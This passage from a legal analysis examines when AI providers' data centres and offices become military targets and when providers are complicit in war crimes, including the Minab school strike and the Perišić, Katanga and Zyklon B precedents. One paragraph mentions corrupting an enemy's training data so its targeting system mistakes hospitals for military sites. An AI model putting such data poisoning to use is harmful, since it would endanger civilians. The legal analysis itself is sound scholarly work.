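| The bank permanently loses data | Does not count | Disputed, because lawyers disagree on whether data is an object |

A commander would still have to count the indirect harm of a bank failure if it was foreseeable that people would be unable to buy food for long enough to go hungry. It is unsettled whether a system's loss of function counts when it causes no physical harm. Moffet and Travers are more worried about water, electricity and transport, which increasingly depend on the same data centres. The loss of a data hall that controlled desalination plants would weigh heavily in a Gulf state, and attacking it might also breach the separate ban on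 destroying things a population needs to survive. But most of the publicly reported disruption of early March, such as failing bank apps and a taxi service that was down for two days, would weigh little or nothing, whether or not loss of function counts by itself.

Attackers have to consider only the effects they can foresee, and cloud companies rarely disclose who uses which building. That secrecy doesn't help an attacker much, because one that cannot tell whether a hospital rents space in a data hall will often be unable to tell whether an army does, and must then presume that the hall is civilian.

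### Striking one copy of a model

Commercial models usually run in several regions at once. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several backed-up sites still gives a definite advantage, but a smaller one that weighs less against the civilian harm. This is doubtful for some systems, because a trained model is a file, and destroying one of ten copies achieves nothing if the other nine are intact. A strike can, however, destroy the computing capacity needed to run the model.

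If a network's ten sites share the work equally and each can handle 20 percent more than its current load, destroying one leaves capacity for 10.8 units of work when users need only ten. Destroying two reduces capacity to 9.6 units, a shortfall of 4 percent, and destroying three raises the shortfall to 16 percent. The Pentagon's manual requires an advantage to be "concrete and perceptible". One strike on this network would hardly meet that standard, unless the site had something the others lacked, such as scarce chips or closeness to the front. An attacker that could realistically hit three sites would have a better case, because many states assess the advantage of an attack as a whole.

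The Gulf strikes support both sides of this argument. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* notes that traffic moved to other zones and regions, so service degraded but did not stop everywhere. Yet several zones failed together, and some customers lost data permanently. An investigator should therefore ask a company how its military workload actually moved after an outage, rather than rely on a diagram of how it is supposed to move. Replication makes each site less valuable to an attacker, but it exposes more of the provider's other customers to risk by putting military work in more buildings.

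### What separating the servers achieves

IHL requires warring states to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest three ways to do this with data centres. A state can keep military work out of shared centres, as South Korea did with its own defence data centre. It can put military data in separate buildings or in mobile units, which Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If it must share, it can avoid centres that hold health or banking data.

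Moffet and Travers think states have a duty to separate military and civilian assets physically. Klonowska and Schmitt think the duty applies only as far as is practicable, and Israel argues that commercial clouds give it capabilities its own centres cannot match. It is also unclear who must act, since the host state, the state using the servers and the company might all be able to. *Clouds of war*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament institute, lists this among the questions that need clarifying. Rodenhäuser and colleagues say companies should also segregate military from civilian assets as far as feasible.

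Only physically separating military from civilian systems protects civilian customers against a drone strike. Encryption and separate accounts keep tenants out of each other's data, but a fire destroys everyone's. Separation also makes the military building a clearer target. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, with data centres in Iowa and Virginia, and the Harvard legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept that a centre supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract is targetable. Civilian customers benefit most from separation if the enemy knows which building is military, but companies have reasons to keep exact locations secret, and an enemy that knows only the city may hit the wrong building.

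### Head offices and training sites

A provider's researchers usually work in an office, while training runs in a data centre that may be far away. Anthropic trained Claude partly on 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana. Asked whether this made the site a kind of bomb factory, Kalpouzos said that depended on how it was being used at the moment of attack. It could be targetable if it was then training the model used in military operations, for instance to recognise objects better. Training that finished before the war is not enough to make it a target, and Klonowska and Schmitt agree.

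The ordinary case falls between these: a site training next year's general model, which an army may or may not buy. Its "purpose" could in principle bring it within Article 52(2), but Klonowska and Schmitt require the future military use to be practically certain. The military advantage of destroying it is also speculative. Destroying an unfinished model would not have affected the 38 days of American strikes on Iran, and the Pentagon later replaced Claude with other companies' models. Such a site should normally count as civilian, though that could change in a long war if a government had ordered that particular model for its targeting systems and had no substitute.

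The case for treating a head office as a military objective is even weaker, because lawyers, recruiters and researchers working on general models make no effective contribution to military action. But if one floor houses the team that sends nightly corrections to a targeting platform during a campaign, that floor contributes to the fighting much as a repair depot does. Under the prevailing view, the whole building may then become a military objective if striking it would really disrupt the corrections. The engineers would mostly keep their protection as civilians, as munitions workers do, so a daytime strike that killed hundreds of them and their colleagues could easily be disproportionate.

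### The property in cases A to F

| Case | Property most likely to be a military objective | Provider's head office |
|---|---|---|
| A: open weights | The armed force's own machines | Civilian |
| B: ordinary commercial access | The hall that processes the intercepted calls, if losing it would set the army back | Civilian |
| C: adapted government model | The classified servers, whoever owns them | Civilian, unless staff there supply wartime updates |
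| D: embedded engineer | The military headquarters and the equipment in it | As in case C |
| E: analysis run by the provider | The office where the analysts work and the servers they use | A military objective if they work there |
| F: case C after warnings | As in case C | As in case C |

In case B the provider may own nothing that qualifies as a military objective, because the data hall often belongs to a cloud host. The hall may also be in a country outside the war. For example, the Israeli military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Even if a hall there met both conditions of Article 52(2), bombing it would be a use of force against a state that was not a party to the conflict.

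In case F the servers do the same work after management renews the contract as they did before, so their status does not change.

In case E, the office is open to attack for longer than the analysts who work there. On the ICRC's view, analysts who take part in hostilities only through separate acts regain their protection when they go home. The office can remain a military objective overnight, because the provider intends to use it for the same work in the morning. The rule on precautions requires the enemy to wait until the rooms are empty if the delay would put it at little disadvantage.

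## Whether there was a crime, and whether the provider contributed to it

A supplier can be a criminal accomplice only if somebody else has committed a crime. A strike that kills a civilian may be lawful, or it may break IHL without being a crime. Public argument about AI and targeting tends to overlook this and infer complicity from a civilian's death and the use of a company's model.

A court can convict an accomplice without first convicting the principal, the person who commits the crime. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that this is possible even if nobody has identified the principals. The evidence must still show that some person did the forbidden act with the required state of mind. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) concludes that if a fully autonomous system did everything, with no guilty person behind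 it, there would be no crime to aid. Decision-support systems mostly avoid this problem because an officer approves the strike, so a prosecutor can investigate what the officer knew.

An engineer can be guilty even when the officer is innocent. Suppose an engineer notices that the system has listed a refugee shelter as a barracks, wants the shelter hit, and lets the listing through to an officer who suspects nothing. She isn't an accomplice, because he committed no crime, but she may be a principal who committed the crime through him. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), expressly provides for this form of liability. Coco gives the example of a state official who secretly corrupts an enemy's training data so that the enemy's targeting system mistakes hospitals for military sites. Coco would treat the official as having committed the crime himself,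 if corrupting the data counts as an "attack".

### What makes a strike a war crime

Two war crimes in the Rome Statute cover most of the relevant cases. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, with a parallel crime for civilian objects such as schools. The prosecutor must prove that the accused directed an attack at civilians who were not taking a direct part in hostilities, that he meant to target them, and that he acted in an armed conflict and knew of it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone died.

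The other crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage. The word "clearly" makes this crime narrower than the ordinary rule of proportionality, so a commander can break the rule without committing the crime. The Statute lists this crime only for wars between states.

Suppose a model wrongly labels a water tanker as a missile launcher, an officer approves the strike, and the driver dies. The officer meant to hit a launcher, so he did not intend to attack a civilian. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) treats such cases as a question of whether relying on the system was a reasonable mistake of fact. Whether a mistake was reasonable matters a great deal under IHL, but Article 32 of the ICC Statute excuses a mistake that removes the required intent and does not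 say that the mistake must be reasonable. Under that article, a careless officer who honestly believed he was firing at a launcher has a defence, though the more careless he was, the harder it will be to believe him.

A correct recommendation can also contribute to a crime. Israeli officers reportedly had permission to accept up to fifteen civilian deaths for one junior militant, although the Israeli military says it assesses each strike individually. Scharf and Bazzy quote Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, who allows that fifteen deaths might sometimes be proportionate but denies that anyone can set a tolerable number for a whole category of targets. If an officer bombs a family home to kill a low-ranking fighter, knowing that the harm is clearly excessive, the software's correct identification of the fighter doesn't excuse him. An investigator who looks only for errors in the model's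 output would miss this case.

### When a mistake is no excuse

Prosecutors have three ways to argue that a strike based on a wrong recommendation was criminal. The strongest relies on recklessness, meaning that the attacker saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway. In its commentary on Additional Protocol I, the ICRC says that someone "wilfully" attacks civilians if he accepts the possibility of doing so, even if he isn't certain. The Yugoslavia tribunal followed this reading when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb troops besieging Sarajevo. But Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and Coco notes that the ICC has demanded a high degree of certainty about the criminal outcome.

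The difference matters for lists that officers know to be imperfect. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that Lavender, the Israeli system described earlier, was right about nine times in ten. Suppose an officer approves strikes on 100 people from such a list without checking any of them. On the *Galić* approach, he has accepted the possibility that each person is a civilian, and he is probably guilty of attacking the ten or so who are. Under Article 30, he can say he believed each person was very probably a fighter. The prosecutor can answer that he was practically certain of attacking some civilians, even if he could not say which. The prosecutor has the better moral argument, but the crime concerns the object of a particular attack, so a court might well side with the officer.

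A prosecutor can also argue that the attacks were indiscriminate, meaning not aimed at specific military objectives. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack. But the trial judges in *Galić* held that indiscriminate attacks may qualify as direct attacks on civilians, since judges can infer what the commander intended from the choice of weapon, the number of civilian victims and the persistence of the attacks. Approving thousands of names at 20 seconds each could be evidence of this kind, especially if the commander continued after learning who had died.

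The weakest of the three arguments is that the force failed to verify the target. That failure breaks the rule on precautions but is not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute. It matters more as evidence. An officer who refuses to look at a photograph because he suspects what it shows is in a much worse position than one who never thought to ask for it.

Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, argues that AI creates no special problem, since soldiers who kill civilians by mistake also go unpunished. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that accidents without intent or knowledge fall outside the definitions of war crimes, but denies that the resulting gap is inevitable. She thinks errors in AI-assisted targeting usually come from people and machines in combination, so comparing human mistakes with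 machine mistakes is misleading. Former officials quoted by O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, offer some support for this, saying that the targeting systems in the Iran war largely worked as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. If Bo is right, investigators should also examine whoever decided how fast the reviewers had to work, because that person may have known about a risk the reviewers did not see.

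### The school in Minab

Three missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February, during morning lessons. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room after the first strike, and the second hit that room. The buildings next door belonged to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and were a lawful target. Officers at US Central Command reportedly drew up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency records without checking them against recent images.

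The official account has come out slowly. By July the inquiry had been with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings that month, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Much of the detail comes from American press reports in September, which CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarised for Chinese readers. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.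 Palantir's spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

Before these details emerged, Just Security concluded that the strike was on its face a breach of the rule of distinction because the building was a school. The United States would excuse an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military, but attackers have a separate duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Just Security found it hard to see how a force could meet that duty while using data that was years out of date for a fixed building that satellites could plainly see. It still doubted that anyone had committed a war crime, since nobody in the chain of approval appeared to have known about the school.

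The September reports make the failure to verify look worse, but they still don't establish intent. The analyst who knew about the building did not plan the strike, and the planners apparently did not know about the building. Intent has to exist in one person's mind, so a court cannot establish it by combining one employee's note with another's order.

Recklessness would be difficult to prove too. Staff who believed that Maven would warn them about old data were careless, but they had not accepted the possibility of hitting a school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a similar point about the reviewers, who would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared new images with old ones. This assessment could change if it emerged that someone senior knew the database was full of stale entries and ordered the strikes regardless, or that someone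 learned what the first missile had hit in time to stop the others. The risk of outdated data was familiar, since in 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map.

According to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law is more realistic because it requires only negligence. Dereliction is not a war crime, however, so a conviction for it would not make a supplier an accomplice to one.

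On the evidence now public, there is no war crime at Minab that Palantir or Anthropic could have aided. Their contribution is also uncertain. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive part in choosing this target. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that such systems amplify existing failures and build them into how a force works, and Just Security warns that Maven may have passed on an old mistake with false analytical confidence. These are good reasons to design the software differently and perhaps to blame its makers, but amplifying a mistake does not make it a war crime.

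### Help with a substantial effect

Suppose a commander used a company's AI in committing a war crime. International tribunals convict people for aiding and abetting if their practical help, encouragement or moral support had a substantial effect on the crime. The helper need not have agreed anything with the perpetrator. The help may also come long before the crime and from far away, as the Yugoslavia tribunal held in its *Delalić* and *Blaškić* appeals. The test for direct participation in hostilities is much narrower on this point. Under the ICRC's guidance, an engineer whose work had no close link to a particular operation would keep their protection from attack. An engineer who finished adapting a model in California two years before a massacre can therefore be legally protected from attack and still have made the contribution that complicity requires.

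The judges never quantified "substantial". The ICC's position is less settled. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists", including by providing the means. Coco notes persuasive reasons for requiring a substantial effect there too, but in 2016 an ICC trial chamber set no minimum and required only that the help furthered, advanced or facilitated the offence.

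Whatever the threshold, the provider's system must have had an effect on the crime itself, so an investigator must trace that effect strike by strike. Klare describes how Maven identified the unit best placed to hit a target and proposed routes and munitions. If a commander decides by himself to bomb a crowded market and uses the platform to find the nearest aircraft and the right bomb, the platform has helped him carry out the crime even though it was not used to choose the victims. But if the same headquarters ran a translation model on a hundred phone calls that day, none of them about the market, the translation model had no effect on this crime.

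A supplier can contribute to a crime even if its product also has lawful uses. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the SS with Zyklon B, a common pesticide, for use at Auschwitz. Other customers used the same product against lice. A product's lawful uses matter mostly to the question of whether the seller knew about the unlawful one.

### The rise and fall of specific direction

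For eleven months, the Yugoslavia tribunal required prosecutors to prove more than a substantial effect. Momčilo Perišić was the chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, which sent weapons, fuel and officers to the Bosnian Serb army while it besieged Sarajevo and later murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica. The trial judges sentenced him to 27 years in 2011, but the appeals chamber acquitted him of all charges in February 2013. It held that prosecutors must prove the help was "specifically directed" at the crimes, a phrase from the tribunal's 1999 *Tadić* judgment, and must prove this explicitly when the helper is remote. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing atrocities, and the appeals judges thought the aid might have been meant for the war.

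In September 2013 the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to follow this reasoning. They found that specific direction was not part of customary law, and upheld the conviction and 50-year sentence of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, for helping rebels who terrorised civilians in Sierra Leone. In January 2014 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber, sitting with different judges, rejected *Perišić* in *Šainović and others*, and it did so again in 2015.

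An AI provider would much prefer the 2013 rule. If an army used an adapted model in 1,000 strikes, 20 of them deliberate attacks on civilians, the other 980 would be powerful evidence under *Perišić* that the provider had supported a war effort. The prosecutor would need more specific evidence, such as a feature built to find the people whom the army was unlawfully killing. Under *Šainović*, the prosecutor could concentrate on the 20 and show that the model had a substantial effect on them.

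The threat *Taylor* poses to providers is limited by its facts. The judges found that attacks on civilians were the rebels' operational strategy, so almost any military help to them was help with the crimes. General support for an army that mostly obeys the law is much weaker evidence of help with any particular crime, even without a requirement of specific direction. Defence lawyers will probably keep citing *Perišić*, but a provider would be unwise to rely on it. The dispute over specific direction matters less at the ICC, because the Statute's requirement that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime already excludes much ordinary commerce.

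### If another supplier stood ready

Companies often say that refusing a contract would have changed nothing, because a competitor would have taken it. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has given evidence that supports this argument. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Sankar lists replacements for Claude, including open-weight models and models from three rival companies, and says that operations did not suffer.

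The argument that someone else would have given the same help is mostly a bad defence to a charge of aiding and abetting. The appeals judges in *Blaškić* held that prosecutors need not prove that the crime would have failed without the help. Courts look at the effect the help actually had. A getaway driver cannot escape conviction by showing that a friend would have driven instead, because the friend could have used the same defence if he had driven.

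Replaceability matters much more if a prosecutor charges the provider as a co-perpetrator, one of several people who committed the crime together. Coco explains that the ICC then requires an "essential" contribution, one without which the plan would have collapsed. A provider will rarely meet this condition if the armed force can switch to another model.

In March, the Pentagon expected to need more than a month just to start moving off Anthropic's products, so a refusal in the middle of the campaign could have had some effect. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If that is right, the platform's effect on any crime committed with it could easily be substantial, while the effect of one interchangeable model inside it might be small. The integrator therefore faces more legal risk under this part of the law than the model's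 provider does, and its sales claims could become evidence.

### The software as co-perpetrator

Scharf and Bazzy fear that when many people build, buy, run and obey a targeting system, none of them will be held responsible. They want courts to treat the system as an unindicted "digital co-perpetrator" and to convict the people around it, from programmers and procurement officers to commanders, as its accessories. Their model is the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped arm the attackers of the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him under Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, which covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose.

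A developer who expects punishment only for what she knows has a reason not to ask how the customer uses her system. One advantage of the proposal is that it would weaken that incentive. It also needs no new treaty.

But the proposal doesn't supply the crime that is missing when a strike is a mistake. Katanga's conviction depended on crimes committed by human fighters who meant to kill the villagers. Software has no intentions, as Scharf and Bazzy accept, so calling it a co-perpetrator doesn't create a crime for anyone to be an accessory to. Coco points out that Article 25(3)(d) refers to a "group of persons", which makes it hard to apply to a machine acting without coordinated human direction. He thinks it could apply to a technology supplier who knowingly maintains an AI system for a client the supplier knows intends to commit crimes. That is a strong case for prosecution, and it needs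 no digital co-perpetrator because the client is the principal.

Scharf and Bazzy's standard for state of mind is also a problem. It would extend responsibility to people who "knew or should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards. "Should have known" describes negligence, but Article 25(3)(d) requires an intentional contribution, made either to further the group's criminal activity or with knowledge that the group intends to commit the crime. The standard also resembles one that Scharf and Bazzy reject a few pages earlier.

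The Yugoslavia tribunal used the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise to convict people who shared a criminal plan and contributed significantly to it. In its extended form, the doctrine also makes them responsible for crimes outside the plan that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it. Some scholars would apply the extended form to AI. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake argue that participating in an AI-assisted military infrastructure should be enough for responsibility, whatever the individual intended. Scharf and Bazzy reject the extended form because they consider it in effect a negligence standard with weak foundations. The Cambodian war crimes court refused to recognise it, and the ICC has never applied it.

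Joint criminal enterprise, in any form, fits suppliers badly because it requires a shared criminal plan. A contract to supply intelligence software is a shared plan, but not a criminal one. Coco adds that developers and officers know different things, and that some developers finish their part months or years before anyone uses the system. He also insists that even the extended form needs a human being who committed the unplanned crime. The doctrine would fit executives who had agreed with a customer to help it drive out or kill a civilian population, but prosecutors who could prove that agreement would hardly need the doctrine.

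### The contribution in cases A to F

For each case in the table, assume that an officer has deliberately attacked a group of civilians with the AI's help. The answers cover only whether the provider contributed to the crime, and a conviction would also require the right state of mind.

| Case | What the provider did that bears on the crime | Substantial effect? | Specifically directed, if a court revived *Perišić*? |
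|---|---|---|---|
| A: open weights | Published a model for everyone | Doubtful | No |
| B: ordinary commercial access | Processed calls that may have led to the victims | Only if a summary helped to find or attack them | No |
| C: adapted government model | Adapted the model that ranked targets | Probably, if officers used the ranking for this attack | Not without a feature meant for unlawful attacks |
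| D: embedded engineer | Tuned the ranking during the campaign | Probably, and easier to trace | Only if her changes were aimed at the victims |
| E: analysis run by the provider | Located the victims and sent the coordinates | Yes | Probably |
| F: case C after warnings | Renewed the contract and kept supporting the system | Probably, for later attacks that the renewal made easier | Arguable |

The provider's contribution to a crime is doubtful in Case A because it gave the officer only what it gave everyone. Judges would probably say that the armed force built its own tool from public material. Distance alone is no defence, though, and an open model can contribute as much to a crime as a commercial one. The answer could be different if the provider had published a model trained specifically to identify members of an ethnic group.

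In case E the analysts may be more than accomplices. Their contribution was essential to that strike, so if they had agreed to the attack and knew that the people at those coordinates were civilians, a prosecutor could charge them as co-perpetrators. If only the officer knew, the analysts still helped him substantially, but they lacked the guilty mind.

Case F depends on dates. Suppose the contract ran until December, the warnings arrived in May and management signed the renewal in June. The renewal did not contribute to crimes committed in April. It also contributed little to crimes in August, because the customer would still have had the model under the old contract, unless the renewal immediately added new features. Updates and technical support that the provider supplied between May and August could count as contributions, so an investigator needs the maintenance records as well as the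 signed contract. The warnings don't make the contribution any larger, but the managers' guilt may depend on them.

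## What the provider's people must have known or intended

An executive who has contributed to a war crime is guilty only if her state of mind meets a legal test, and three tests are in use. The knowledge standard in customary international law requires her to know that she is helping with a crime. The purpose standard in Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute requires her to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Under Article 25(3)(d), the provision on common-purpose liability, it is enough that she intentionally contributes to a group's crime, knowing that the group intends to commit it.

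The same executive can be guilty under one test and innocent under another. Suppose her company has adapted a model for a defence ministry, and an army unit uses it to find the homes of suspected militants. In May an employee shows her messages in which the unit's officers admit many of the men are civilians and agree to bomb the houses anyway. She is horrified. In June she still approves an update the unit has asked for, because refusing could cost the company its largest contract. In August the unit uses the update to find a teacher's house and kills him, knowing he is a civilian.

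### Knowledge under customary law

Under customary law this executive is almost certainly guilty, because she knew what the unit intended and approved the update anyway. Neither her horror nor her commercial motive is a defence.

She didn't need to know about the teacher either. The Case Matrix Network, an online collection of international case law, quotes the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2016 judgment in the trial of the Serbian politician Vojislav Šešelj. The judges held that a helper must be aware of the crime's essential elements, including the perpetrator's intent, but need not know exactly which crime he intends or commits.

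The difference between knowing about a crime and wanting it decided the 2004 appeal of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general. The trial judges had convicted him of taking part in the genocide at Srebrenica, relying partly on an intercepted conversation. According to the extract in the Case Matrix Network, the appeals judges found it unreasonable to treat what he learned from that conversation as proof that he shared the plan. They convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide instead, and reduced his sentence from 46 years to 35.

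It is less clear how sure the executive must be. According to the Case Matrix Network, the judges who heard the appeal of Vinko Pandurević, a Bosnian Serb brigade commander, held that it was enough for him to be aware that one of several crimes would probably happen, if one of them then did. They rejected his argument that a helper must at least know that some crime will definitely happen. This standard matters to a provider's lawyer because executives who are warned about a customer are rarely certain that a crime will follow.

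### What "purpose" means in Article 25(3)(c)

*Contemporary accomplices?*, published on the ICRC's law and policy blog in October 2026, discusses whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable for war crimes under the Rome Statute. For most providers, the biggest obstacle to a conviction under Article 25(3)(c) is the word "purpose", which lawyers have read in several ways.

On a strict reading, the executive is guilty only if she wants to help the crime, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else she wants. She would have been happier if the unit had killed nobody, so she is innocent on this reading. A supplier whose bonus rose with the number of houses hit would still be guilty, because the attacks would be his means of earning the bonus.

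Under a more widely used reading, the helper must aim to make the crime easier to commit but need only know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The ICC's trial judges adopted this reading in 2016 in *Bemba and others*, a case about bribed witnesses. Ventura (2020) concludes that the judgment clarified the mental test. The test still doesn't settle the executive's case, which depends on how a court describes her aim. If the update's only function was to find the houses that the unit wanted to bomb, she meant to make the bombing easier. If it was a routine release that also improved the ministry's payroll system, a court could say that she only meant to keep a customer.

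On a loose reading, judges may infer purpose when someone helped deliberately and knew what the help was for. The executive would then be guilty, much as under customary law. The obvious objection is that this reading gives the word "purpose" almost no effect, even though the states that drafted the Statute chose it over "knowledge".

None of these readings requires the helper to share the perpetrator's intent. Coco notes that a person who helps with a genocide need only be aware that the perpetrator wants to destroy the group. He also describes an intelligence officer who oversees the development of a tool that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer sees how the government could misuse it, and the government later uses the flags to detain people arbitrarily. In Coco's view, the officer's guilt would depend on whether the applicable law requires purpose, as would that of many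 software developers.

### Whether Ngaïssona settles it

The most useful recent judgment is against Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, whom the ICC convicted in July 2025 as an accessory to crimes by the Anti-Balaka militias in the Central African Republic and sentenced to twelve years. He had financed the militias, supported them logistically and acted as their political front man. According to *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* (Heinze, 2025), the judges followed *Bemba and others* in holding that an accessory must act for the purpose of helping but need not want every particular crime to happen. They found that Ngaïssona had acted for the purpose of facilitating the attack. For the rest of the mental element, it was enough that he knew of the militias' violent anti-Muslim agenda, and he did not need to know all the details of the crimes.

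Judge Kovács dissented on this point. He also thought the particular cruelty the fighters inflicted on one victim went beyond what anyone giving general support could have foreseen.

The judgment brings the ICC closer to customary law, but it doesn't settle the case of a commercial supplier. Ngaïssona was on the militias' side, so the judges did not have to read the word very broadly to find that he meant to help them attack. The executive in the example, by contrast, wants to be paid and might have sold the same update to the other side. One trial chamber's reading also doesn't bind the next. Anderson (2026), in *ICC*, reports that the court convicted Mahamat Said, a senior figure in the Seleka movement, in late September 2026, so a lawyer should also check that judgment for anything it adds about accomplices.

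Ngaïssona's defence also argued that some of his payments were closer to humanitarian aid than to funding an armed struggle. Some scholars would convict for such "neutral" help only if it increased the risk of the crime. The judges refused to add this condition, which is not in the Statute. Heinze criticises the refusal because Article 25(3)(c) could then cover marginal assistance. For an AI provider, the ordinary nature of its service is therefore a weaker defence than it may have hoped. If almost any contribution is enough, a company that sells the same product to everyone is protected mainly by the mental test.

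### Katanga and the group's intention

Prosecutors may be able to avoid the argument about purpose by using Article 25(3)(d), under which knowledge of the group's intention is enough. Germain Katanga's conviction in 2014 rested on such knowledge. According to a summary of the judgment in Congo Planet (2014), he made a significant contribution by helping an Ngiti militia plan its operation against Bogoro, a village whose people were mostly Hema. He knew that the militia planned to target them. Its plan included murder, attacks on civilians, pillage and the destruction of property. The fighters also committed rape and sexual slavery, but the judges acquitted Katanga of those charges because they found that these crimes were not part of the plan.

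The judges in Katanga would very probably have convicted the executive. The unit's officers had agreed to bomb civilians' houses, she knew this when she approved the update, and she approved it deliberately. Her own aims would not have mattered. Rethinking SLIC's *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court* similarly argues that, for arms dealers, lawyers may have overstated the importance of the purpose requirement, because Article 25(3)(d) also covers assistance.

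There is a good argument against using Article 25(3)(d) so freely. If knowledge alone is enough whenever a group commits the crime, the purpose requirement in Article 25(3)(c) protects only those who help lone criminals, and most war crimes involve more than one person. Judges who want to preserve the requirement could insist on strict proof of the group and its plan. The officers who agreed to bomb the houses are such a group, but an army as a whole is not one merely because some of its soldiers commit crimes. If a single pilot had misused the system to kill a personal enemy, Article 25(3)(d) would not apply.

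| What the executive thinks when she approves the update | Knowledge standard | Purpose standard | Group's criminal intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the unit to kill the men | Met | Met | Met |
| She knows that the unit means to kill civilians but wants only the contract | Met | Depends on the reading | Met |
| She strongly suspects it and avoids finding out | Arguable | Probably not met | Arguable |
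| She knows that the model makes mistakes and nothing more | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The ICC prosecutor's office also has a policy on how it intends to apply the Statute to crimes that people commit or assist by digital means. The policy can make prosecutors more willing to investigate a software supplier, but it cannot change what they must prove about the supplier's state of mind. The policy's first test, according to *Persecution by Other Means* (Freeman, 2026), is unrelated to targeting. It concerns the Mexican government's actions against journalists from 2018 to 2024, which a new report treats as possible grounds to investigate the crime of persecution.

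### Two cases about chemicals

Both of the main industrial precedents concern chemicals that also had ordinary uses. In the Zyklon B trial of 1946, prosecutors charged Bruno Tesch and two others from his pest-control firm with supplying the gas while knowing that the SS would use it to kill people. They did not have to show that any of the men wanted those deaths.

A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch described proposing the gas to the army as a way of killing Jews. Tesch denied knowing that anyone had used it on people. His deputy, Karl Weinbacher, ran the firm while Tesch travelled, sometimes for 200 days a year. The court convicted both men, and the British authorities hanged them.

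The third man, a technician named Joachim Drosihn, was acquitted. The court gave no reasons, but the judge advocate, the lawyer who advised its members, had told them that if Drosihn had no power to influence or prevent the deliveries, nothing he knew could make him guilty. Junior engineers at an AI company can take only limited reassurance from this, because Drosihn did not decide on the sales, while an engineer who personally tunes a ranking for an attack contributes to it herself, however junior she is.

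Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The textile industry uses this chemical, but Saddam Hussein's government made mustard gas from it and used the gas against Iranians and Kurds. Van Anraat said he believed the chemical was for textiles, but the Dutch courts did not accept this and convicted him of complicity in war crimes. After his appeals, his sentence was sixteen and a half years.

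The same courts acquitted Van Anraat of complicity in genocide over the same shipments, because prosecutors had not proved he knew that Iraq's leaders meant to destroy the Kurds as a group. Dutch law also helped the prosecution. Its definition of intent includes knowingly accepting a considerable chance that something will happen, which is easier to prove than purpose and probably easier than knowledge.

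An AI provider's position differs from both cases, mainly because targeting is not in itself a crime. Gassing prisoners is always a crime, and poison gas was already illegal in war when Van Anraat made his sales. A court that found these men knew how the customer was using the chemical had therefore found that they knew of a crime. A provider can know that an army ranks targets with its model without knowing of any crime.

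Quantities also reveal less about the use of a model than of a chemical. An army that uses up a chemical has to reorder it, and a large enough order can show that the stated use is false. A customer doesn't use up a model, and a million requests could all be translations of supply lists. But a provider that runs its own service may have a record of every question the customer asked, whereas Tesch could not see inside Auschwitz from his office in Hamburg. It is therefore harder to infer knowledge from the sale of a general-purpose model, but easier to prove it if somebody at the company has read the logs.

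### What an error rate proves

Providers know that their models make mistakes, and critics sometimes treat this as knowledge that innocent people will die. If a model's target recommendations are wrong 10 percent of the time and an army requests 100 of them, on average ten will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^100, or about 99.997 percent.

Errors that come from the same bad data are not independent. If the 100 recommendations come in ten batches of ten, and each batch depends on a database that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the average is still ten errors, but the chance of at least one error falls to 65 percent. If all 100 depend on one such database, the chance is 10 percent. A single stale database probably explains the strike on the school in Minab better than random error does.

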